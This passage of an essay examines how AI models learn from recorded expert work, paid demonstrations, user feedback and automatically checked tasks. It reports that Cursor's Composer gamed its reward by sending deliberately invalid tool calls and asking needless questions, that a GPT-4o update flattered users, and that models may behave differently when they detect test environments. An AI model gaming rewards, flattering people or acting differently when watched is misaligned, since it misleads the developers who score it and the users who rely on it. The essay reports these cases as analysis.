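This is roughly what we should expect if the tool was passing on the best agents' habits, since those agents had the least to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give more direct evidence. When the software failed and stopped making suggestions, agents who had been using it still did better than before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. The wording of low-skill agents' chats also became more like that of high-skill agents, which the paper describes as suggestive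 evidence.

Some of the gain must have had other causes. The tool also improved the agents' English and linked them to the company's technical documents, and a model could do both without having seen a top performer at work. The study can't completely separate these effects, but it does show that even a model as old as GPT-3 can help people learn a job faster when it is trained on recorded work.

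Support chats are unusually good training material because the text records nearly all the work, including what the customer said and what the agent replied. A session lasts about 40 minutes, and the outcome is usually clear by the end. An adjuster's file leaves out most of her work, and the outcome may not be clear for six months. Even in support, the tool offered no suggestions on topics where it had too few training examples. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which an agent had seldom met but the training chats still covered.

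*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that AI could improve agents' interactions with customers without raising the share of problems they solved. As in the tutoring experiment, a good manner was easier to pass on than good answers. The best agents again got faster, but their service got worse by both subjective and objective measures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see a problem with training the next version of such a tool on its users' chats. The top agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The chats would therefore contain fewer of the agents' own ideas and more of the old model's suggestions. An insurer that starts recording its adjusters only after they all work with AI will have the same problem.

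### Meta records its own staff

Meta tried to collect recordings of skilled office work from its own employees. In April 2026 it announced that it was putting tracking software on the computers of its US staff. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, the program, called the Model Capability Initiative, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and took occasional screenshots.

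Meta's stated reason for the programme was that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from a dropdown menu, according to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). According to Eastern Eye's *Meta pauses AI tracking programme after employee backlash over workplace surveillance*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave staff a more ambitious reason, arguing that AI learns by watching highly skilled people work and that Meta's employees had the expertise to teach it.

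Meta's AI training program may have recorded why employees acted as well as how they used software. Jacobs reports in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that it covered more than 200 applications and websites and captured the contents of emails and messages. Some employees concluded that it also logged code changes, browsing history and whatever people copied and pasted. One of them wrote that an AI trained on all this would know which dropdown to click, what to select and what to do next. Meta called the employees' claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical details. If the employees were right, the log would include both an action and the message that prompted it.

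Employees could not at first opt out of the programme. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Meta was about to cut a tenth of its workforce. Catalini and colleagues assume that experts cannot organise against selling what they know, but these experts shared an employer and an internal message board, and more than 1,800 of them eventually signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that it would be used to train their replacements.

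Meta partly relented on 2 June, when a memo let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Meta scales back internal mouse-tracking tech plan, citing staff concerns*). The petitioners still wanted Meta to scrap it. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta then paused the programme, according to a 22 June report (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company see sensitive data*). It was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard reported that participation would be optional if Meta brought it back.

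It is unclear whether any model learned anything from the recordings. According to a report relayed by NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI But It Didn't Go As Planned*, a Meta manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models. The same month, Bosworth reportedly told staff that the data had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had tried the data only in small experiments. Meta has not explained how it used the data.

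Workers' protests may not be enough to stop this kind of recording. Meta's engineers have more bargaining power than most people, yet the company kept the programme going through weeks of protest, with small concessions, and suspended it only after its own security failure. Call centres already keep records of their agents' chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had the text of 3 million of them. The law may be a bigger obstacle in Europe, where legal experts told reporters that tracking like Meta's would probably breach data protection rules.

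A voluntary recording programme would also leave gaps. People who agree to be recorded may do different work from those who refuse, and a pause button lets them leave out sensitive tasks. A claims adjuster might leave out suspected frauds and complaints from bereaved families, which are among the cases where her judgement matters most.

### Buying demonstrations and places to practise

An AI company can avoid most of these objections by paying people who have agreed to supply the data. For its Mercury project, OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers, some from JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. It paid them $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks* adds that outside firms recruited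 the bankers, as well as business students from Harvard and MIT, and that each participant built one model a week.

At that rate, 100 people would produce about 5,200 financial models a year. If each model took ten hours, which is a guess, it would cost $1,500, and the year's work would cost $7.8 million. This is very little for a large AI company, even if it had to do the same for hundreds of occupations.

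Forethought's example of poor data coverage was a prompt and a finished spreadsheet, with no record of the banker's steps. These still give the developer a task and an expert's answer. The developer could let an AI system attempt the task and score the result against the banker's version, and the system might find suitable steps by itself. Scoring is difficult because two good bankers may have sound reasons for making different assumptions about a company's growth.

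Meta's approach looks attractive next to these prices. If 10,000 employees had run the tracking software for eight 40-hour weeks, they would have recorded 3.2 million hours, or about 1,600 years of full-time work, while doing their usual jobs. Buying that many hours at $150 each would cost $480 million. Each hour from the bankers would be worth far more, though, because OpenAI could choose the tasks.

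Other companies sell training environments, where AI systems can practise tasks. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the AI and chip industries, counted more than 35 such companies. Some environments copy well-known websites, such as those of food delivery companies, so that an agent can place thousands of practice orders. A copied site often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds to develop its ChatGPT agent.

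In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, a figure that Barber and Denain repeat in a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI. That amount would buy 50,000 copied websites, so Anthropic presumably meant to spend most of it on something more elaborate. Transformer puts AI companies' total spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computing power.

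The price of computing affects how much it makes sense to spend on each training task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost per task using the price of Grok 4, for which xAI charged customers $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. An attempt at a hard task produced about 100,000 tokens, which cost $1.50. If a model makes 64 attempts in each of five rounds of training, the computing for that one task costs $480. Saving $100 by using a badly designed task that teaches the model nothing would then be foolish. Mechanize expected the computing cost per task to rise about fivefold within a year as attempts grew longer.

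Mechanize sells environments, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The price xAI charges customers is probably higher than what the same computing costs a developer, but the reasoning would still hold at a fraction of that price. The reasoning also helps explain why AI companies pay for carefully made tasks when they could record ordinary work for much less.

### Turning recordings into training examples

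Raw recordings of experts are probably too unstructured to use directly with current methods, according to Transformer. For example, an insurance adjuster might open a claim, answer a message about another, look up a train, then return to the first claim and leave it unfinished because the plumber has not called back. Before a model could learn from this recording, the developer would have to divide it into tasks, work out what she was trying to do in each, remove the train search, and link her work on the first claim to its continuation on Thursday. The developer would also want to know whether she handled the claim well.

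Logging clicks and keystrokes makes part of this easier. A screen video shows that a window has closed but not always which key closed it, whereas a log records the exact next step for the model to predict. A developer with enough logged recordings can train another model to guess the keystrokes in ordinary video, and so use the software tutorials people post online. Language models can also do some of the sorting and labelling. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments, warned in Transformer that trying to produce training material too quickly just gives you "slop".

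Mistakes can also accumulate when a model imitates experts on long tasks. If a model copies an adjuster's steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete a 100-step claim without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An adjuster who opens the wrong file notices and closes it. A model trained only on flawless recordings has no examples of such corrections, so after one wrong step it may be in a situation its training didn't cover and make another. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it would complete 90 per cent of claims without an error, but reaching that accuracy by imitation alone might take many more recordings.

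Recordings of ordinary work, including slips and corrections, can therefore teach a model things that a perfect demonstration can't. In both studies above, the model learned from weak examples as well as good ones. GPT-4o was given a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and the support tool was trained on chats labelled by outcome. Training environments help for a similar reason, because the model makes its own mistakes there and learns which ones it can undo. A developer might therefore start training with recordings and then use an environment to make the model reliable.

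Better processing would not recover the adjuster's reasons, because the recording never contained them. A model can propose reasons, but they may not be hers. The tutoring experiment did not test whether the proposed reasons matched the expert's own, because the researchers judged the guidance by the replies it produced. An insurer could test a model's proposed reasons by asking it to predict what the adjuster would do in unusual new cases, where a wrong reason would lead to a wrong prediction. The insurer could also ask her to think aloud as she works, though that has its own problems.

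The record also omits the options the expert rejected. Chuma and colleagues argue that a person can practise an expert's way of solving a problem only if the record shows what the expert rejected at each step. The tutoring data came close, since it included two replies to each mistake. An insurer could get something similar by giving the same claim to several adjusters, though it would have to pay for each extra opinion.

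Even that would not show what would have happened if the adjusters had acted differently. Suppose they send a surveyor to the 200 most doubtful of 1,000 leaks, and the surveyor finds that 60 are slow leaks that had been dripping for months. If 5 per cent of the other 800 were also slow leaks, the insurer paid 40 claims it could have refused, and the recordings do not show which ones. A perfect imitation of these adjusters would also miss 40 of the 100 slow leaks, however many hours of their work it was trained on. The insurer could improve on the adjusters' choices by surveying a random sample of the other claims, but it would then be collecting new evidence from real decisions.

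A related problem is that some outcomes take a long time to appear. Meta's tracking ran for about two months, which is long enough to record an engineer finishing a piece of software but often too short to show whether it was worth building. A company can fix this by keeping the recordings and adding the outcomes later. That isn't possible when a hired expert builds a financial model for a made-up deal, because the deal will never have an outcome.

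Collins and Thorne argue that scientists form their judgements by talking in small groups of experts, and the same is probably true in a claims office. An adjuster may learn over lunch that a builder has started inflating his estimates. Recording emails and messages, as Meta did, would capture part of this. But the data that Meta exposed to the whole company included private conversations, and people who know that a model will read their messages may share their frankest opinions only in person.

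### What the spending shows

Patel, quoted in Transformer, suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. He and Reed treat the billions of dollars spent on teaching models one skill after another as a sign that models generalise poorly, but the reason for the spending may simply be that it is profitable for now.

Spending alone is weak evidence of how long a company expects a training method to remain useful. Suppose it costs $20 million to train a model to do a junior banker's spreadsheets, and the improved product brings in an extra $4 million of profit a month. The training pays for itself in five months, so a company would still buy the data if it expected a general learner to replace this method in a year, but not if it expected that in three months. Anthropic's reported plans to spend $1 billion in a year therefore suggest that it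 did not expect training environments to become worthless within months, but we can't infer from them what it expected in three years.

The purchases also provide some evidence of generalisation. OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites for an agent that has to use millions of different sites. Practice on one site evidently carries over partly to others, since hundreds of copies would have been almost useless if it didn't carry over at all, and a handful would have been enough if it carried over perfectly. But websites share menus, forms and shopping baskets, so this is little evidence of whether practice at banking would help with insurance claims.

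Meta's finding about dropdown menus is better evidence for Reed than the billions of dollars. A person who can write complicated software does not need training to choose from a menu, but Meta found that its models did. One explanation is that the models had learned mostly from text, which contains almost no practice at looking at a screen and pointing at things. If so, the gap in the data would be cheap to fill, since nearly every office worker can demonstrate the skill. But the finding still supports Reed's view that a model can be capable in one area and surprisingly weak in the next.

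Total spending could rise whether generalisation was getting better or worse. A company might spend more because each occupation needs more data than expected, or because each needs so little that the company can afford to enter hundreds at once. The number of expert hours a company buys to bring a model to the same standard in each new occupation would be a more useful measure. If banking took 50,000 hours, insurance 20,000 and property management 5,000, the model would probably either be applying what it learned in one job to the next or have an improving learning algorithm. If the number stayed near 50,000, Patel and Reed would have a much stronger case.

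Tom Davidson of Forethought draws almost the opposite lesson from the spending. He expects companies to find the money if it can overcome a shortage of data. That seems right for financial models, because there are many former bankers to build them at $150 an hour. It is less convincing where there are few experts or outcomes take a long time to appear.

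## Products trained on their users' behaviour

A company whose AI product has many users can train its models on their reactions, without paying experts for demonstrations or recording its own staff. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, adjusts its models based on which suggestions programmers accept, delete or complain about.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit as she types. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025 (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

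Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In Jain's simplified example, the model's reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion that she has probability p of accepting therefore gives an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training that raises the reward teaches the model to show only suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance.

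The new Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old Tab, which is an assumed figure, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers by interrupting them less, but it isn't clear evidence that the model had become better at writing code.

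By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, and turns their responses into scores. It then adjusts the model's parameters to favour whatever scored well. Cursor tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good.

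Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding environments, before it is trained on real sessions. Jackson and colleagues say these environments work very well because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder. Using real sessions avoids having to guess how that person will behave.

The cycle has to be short because the method needs reactions to the version that it is training. Jain gives the formula behind it:

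∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s)].

Here, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is a suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes it, and R is its score. The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises the average score, J, fastest. The right side is an average over the current model's suggestions, so after each update the old records come from an outdated model.

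Suppose the old version of a model offered two fixes for a bug equally often, while the new version offers the first fix 90 per cent of the time and a third fix 10 per cent of the time. Half the old data concerns the second fix, which the new version no longer offers, and none concerns the third. A developer can partly correct for this by weighting the old examples differently, but weighting can't show how users would react to a fix they have never seen. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data makes it easier to strengthen a habit in the model past the point where it helps.

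Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The newly trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error. Faster replies may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. But small gains can add up when a company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

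### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned ways to raise its score without helping anyone. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples could not lower the score. Composer learned to send invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earned 1 point, failure cost 1 and the model had a 20 per cent chance of success, attempting the task would earn −0.6 on average and an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

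The other reward hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's score came from its edits, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the scoring never penalised asking too many. Without intervention, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the scoring.

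Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real use than in simulation, but less likely to go unchallenged, because users who want their work done will object. That seems right when users can see the failure. A programmer notices at once when Composer asks a pointless question, but householders rarely report an overpayment.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Users can also like a model's faults. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

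In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blames user ratings for the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update. OpenAI scores a model's replies in training by combining several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It thinks that changes to memory and newer training data might also have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

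OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions. It had trained the model on much the same kind of reaction, so this check could easily miss what the training had got wrong.

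But wide use exposed the fault within two days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. The episode supports Reed's view that a company can't find every problem in the lab. It also shows that a quick rating can be a very poor measure of what the company wants. An insurer that trained a claims model on claimants' ratings should expect the model to become generous.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

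Few researchers outside the large companies can study this kind of training directly, because they lack recent user logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). Many use WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they typed. These users didn't rate the replies, so researchers have to infer whether a reply was good from what the user wrote next.

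Users' follow-up messages usually contain no feedback on the answer they received. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-ups and found that 82 per cent contained no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Meta, used a broader definition that included clarifying or refining the original request. By its figures, about 38 per cent of follow-ups in the same collection contained feedback. Under either definition, millions of conversations a day would supply a great deal of feedback.

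One way to use such messages relies on the model's ability to correct itself once someone has complained. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user repeats that she wanted only yes or no. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the original question together with the later complaint and recalculate how probable each word of its reply would have been. The word "yes" remains probable, but the rest of the sentence becomes less so. For each word, the training signal is

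log p(word, given the question and the complaint) − log p(word, given the question alone).

Training makes words with a positive value more likely and words with a negative value less likely. The model thus learns to answer as if it had known the complaint in advance, without anyone having to write a better answer. If the next message is unrelated to the reply, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

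Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that earlier researchers had selected for containing feedback. They then repeated the training for one model, Qwen3-8B, with 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
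| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations improved every score a little, while training on the random ones helped with following instructions but slightly hurt mathematics and coding. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The useful information was in the users' reactions. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the replies in the logs, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written many of those replies.

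Jin and colleagues report much larger gains, but their controls suggest that users' criticism explains only part of them. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite replies that users had criticised, then trained it to prefer the new versions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.9 to 35.2 per cent, but it rose to 34.7 per cent when the model wrote the new replies without seeing the criticism. The criticism mattered more on a test built from later conversations with WildChat users, where the score rose from 32.5 to 46.3 without the criticism and to 52.0 with it. This is what one would expect if users mainly supply information about what they themselves want.

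The researchers also had to discard a lot of poor data. Filtering raised the gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the user-based test and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the standard ones. The filter relied on reward models, programs trained to score replies, so the method worked well only because the researchers already had a fairly good judge of quality.

Training on user feedback can make a model worse at complex requests. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that had annoyed users, with and without showing it the users' complaints, and trained an older model, Vicuna-7B, on each set of rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.9 out of 10 on a set of short questions when trained on the rewrites informed by complaints, compared with 6.4 when trained on the others. On a benchmark of longer and more complex requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with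 26.0 before this training. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may pay less attention to clear instructions.

Some feedback is wrong. Liu and colleagues noticed that people often praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, while Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues trained two reward models on 186,000 examples from WildChat. The larger one beat much bigger conventional reward models on a difficult test of factual accuracy, though not on every test. Correcting just 572 of the examples, in which users' objections to justified refusals had been treated as valid criticism, raised the smaller model's accuracy at recognising correct refusals from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. It also made the model more inclined to favour refusing harmless requests.

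Those 572 examples were 0.3 per cent of the data. The proportion would be far higher in a claims office, because when an adjuster rightly refuses a claim, the claimant will usually say she is wrong.

### What search engines gain from more data

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have. They record which result people click after typing a query and use those clicks to rank the results for the next person who types it. Economists have measured how much extra click data helps, partly because competition authorities want to know whether Google should have to share its data.

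Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its past click data, from 0.1 per cent to all of it. People who did not know where the results came from then rated a sample of them.

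For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and by then they were about as good as Google's. Rare queries, each typed about once a week on average, made up 74 per cent of the traffic. Results for these were still improving when Cliqz used all its data, but were much worse than Google's. The experiment may understate the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts.

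This fits Arrow's idea that learning comes from new problems. If most of an adjuster's hard decisions concern unusual cases, an AI could match her on common claims quite soon but still need data from many insurers for the unusual ones.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gained less from extra data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing in early 2022 and measured how often people clicked on a result as searches for each term accumulated. To separate the effect of data from other changes, such as a news story going stale, they counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing its top result. Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click-through rate by about the same amount.

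They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. In their model, that access gives Bing about nine times as much data, or just over three doublings, so each doubling adds about 0.4 of a percentage point. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and extends a pattern found in new queries to all queries.

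The two results are compatible. Cliqz was far smaller than Bing, so it had more to gain, and Bing's average includes many searches for which it already had plenty of data. Klein and colleagues also describe a Chinese search engine whose search suggestions received 4.6 per cent fewer clicks after it lost access to the market leader's data. The benefit is therefore real, but more data did not transform an established product in any of these cases.

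Allcott and colleagues also measured whether better results attract more users, which is the other half of the feedback loop in the economic models. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. The reversal reduced Bing's market share by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the true drop was probably no more than 9 points. In their simulations, the loop made any shift in market share only about 1 per cent bigger. Search therefore offers little support for the idea that learning from use must produce runaway growth. An AI worker might be different, because an employer would surely notice if its mistakes doubled.

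All these figures describe what data adds to a given algorithm. A search engine that relies on clicks needs someone to have asked an unusual question before, whereas a good language model can read a page and judge whether it answers the question. Forethought expects better algorithms to reduce the need for data in this way, but studies of search logs from 2020 and 2022 can't show how much they already have.

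### Is feedback from users necessary?

There is good evidence that user feedback helps. It improved Cursor's products, small chat models and search results, although the gains were often modest and depended on careful filtering. It is less clear whether feedback is the cheapest way to improve a model, or whether companies need it.

A popular product generates user reactions with almost no extra effort, but the company still has to record and filter them, test each version and deal with the occasional bad release. Cursor has plenty of users, yet it also relies heavily on simulated practice. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it by reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product. For the next version, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The company apparently did not think its users'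 reactions were enough, perhaps because they are more useful for learning what programmers like than for teaching a model to solve harder problems.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that simulated environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake. It might then learn behaviour that it doesn't use in real work.

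The conversation experiments don't suggest that feedback from users is indispensable, in the sense that other sources would fall short however much a company spent on them. When Jin and colleagues scored replies with a general reward model that ignored who the user was, their model reached 77.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 77.9 per cent when the scores reflected each user's history. They also raised a model's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent by using simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in mathematics problems. Human annotators had already marked those steps, so people still supplied the information, but this didn't require a product on sale.

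The amount of user data needed can also be small enough to buy. If each chatbot conversation cost $10, the 14,000 that Kleine Buening and colleagues used would cost $140,000. Paid testers may care less about the answers than real customers do, which could matter a good deal in work where money or health is at stake. Companies have also made large gains without user data in fields where a program can check the answer.

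A decisive experiment would train several copies of the same model with the same algorithm and amount of computing. One copy would learn from real users, one from paid testers, one from simulated users and one from automatically scored tasks. Researchers would then randomly assign each new customer to one of these copies or to a copy without this training, and compare results that had not been used as a score in any of the training. For the claims model, these could be the final cost of each claim and the number of successful appeals.

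The researchers would give each copy the same amount of money, rather than the same number of examples, to find the cheapest route. They would also keep raising the budgets to see whether the other copies levelled off below the one that learned from users, which would suggest that real users are indispensable. The Cliqz experiment comes closest to this design because it held the algorithm fixed and varied only the data, but it did not test a substitute for clicks. Cursor's published test compared the newly trained Composer with an earlier version, so it can't show what the same effort would have achieved with simulated tasks.

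### Customers who refuse and results that come late

AI suppliers that have won business by promising never to train on customers' data can't train on those customers' feedback, even if it is valuable. An insurance adjuster may correct a model's drafts all day without improving the supplier's next model.

Such promises probably remove some of the most useful feedback. Consumers asking for recipes and essays may let a company train on their conversations, while a bank or hospital with skilled staff and difficult cases is more likely to refuse. The promises also make the data less varied. Both Peng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues found that, for the same amount of data, a model learned more from many users than from a few. A supplier that persuaded one large insurer to share everything would still lack what it could learn from a little data from each of hundreds of firms.

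Many occupations also produce too few cases for Cursor's method. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of data. Suppose 10 per cent of Composer's replies lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version reduces this by 3.13 per cent, to about 9.7 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 145,000 replies from each version to detect the difference. A popular coding product could collect them quickly, but an insurer with 50,000 leak claims a year would need nearly six years to collect enough for both versions. The insurer would have to look for much larger improvements or use a method that learns more from each case.

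Delayed feedback is a further problem. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and get feedback from the user only every few hours, or less often. But they think this feedback will be clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

In insurance the wait can be six months, which makes it hard to train on fresh data. If a company released a new claims model every five hours, it would have released almost 900 more by the time it learned how the first one's decisions had turned out. It could keep each version in use for six months, which would make progress very slow, or train on results from a model it had long since replaced. It could also train on an earlier signal that usually predicts the final result, such as whether the householder accepts the offer. But householders will also accept offers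 that are too high, so the insurer would still need to check the model's decisions against what the claims eventually cost.

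## Progress in fields with and without automatic checks

In some kinds of work, a program can tell within seconds whether an answer is right, while an insurer may have to wait until a builder lifts the floor. If AI systems need feedback from real use, they should have advanced quickly where programs can check the work or customers supply a lot of feedback, and slowly elsewhere. Comparing fields is therefore a natural experiment, but a rough one, because the fields with automatic checks also tend to have plenty of public text and a great deal of attention from AI companies.

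### Mathematics without customers

Mathematics is the clearest case of progress without deployment. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, or check a proof line by line if it is in a formal language such as Lean. Checking is usually much easier than solving. As Transformer explains, an AI system can therefore generate many problems, keep the ones whose answers pass the check, and use them to train the next model.

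FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98.

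OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the withheld problems and 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see, a difference that could be chance. Leaked answers therefore don't explain the score, at least up to that point.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the Lean version was originally 17.4 million lines long, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Lean could check the original version even though it was too long for any referee to read.

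An AI system can evidently go beyond the best human work in a field without learning from customers. Students have been asking chatbots for help with mathematics for years, but it is hard to see how their ratings could have taught a model anything about the Riemann hypothesis.

This refutes a stronger claim than Reed's, because he already exempts problems that a program can check conclusively. Mathematics also suits language models because a published proof, unlike a closed claims file, contains most of the steps that led to the result. Mathematicians leave out their failed attempts, but a proof still records much more of the skill than the file does.

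A year earlier, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) had also found the most striking gains in domains with easily verified answers. It attributed them largely to better training methods rather than larger training runs. Epoch AI measured an acceleration that began around 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length. Its measures came mainly from mathematics and programming, so it warned that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to verify.

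### How METR measures progress in software

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, expresses progress in software as the length of task a model can complete. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model has an 80 per cent chance of success when t = h × 0.25^(1/β). For example, if β were 0.8, a model with a ten-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of under two hours.

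Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

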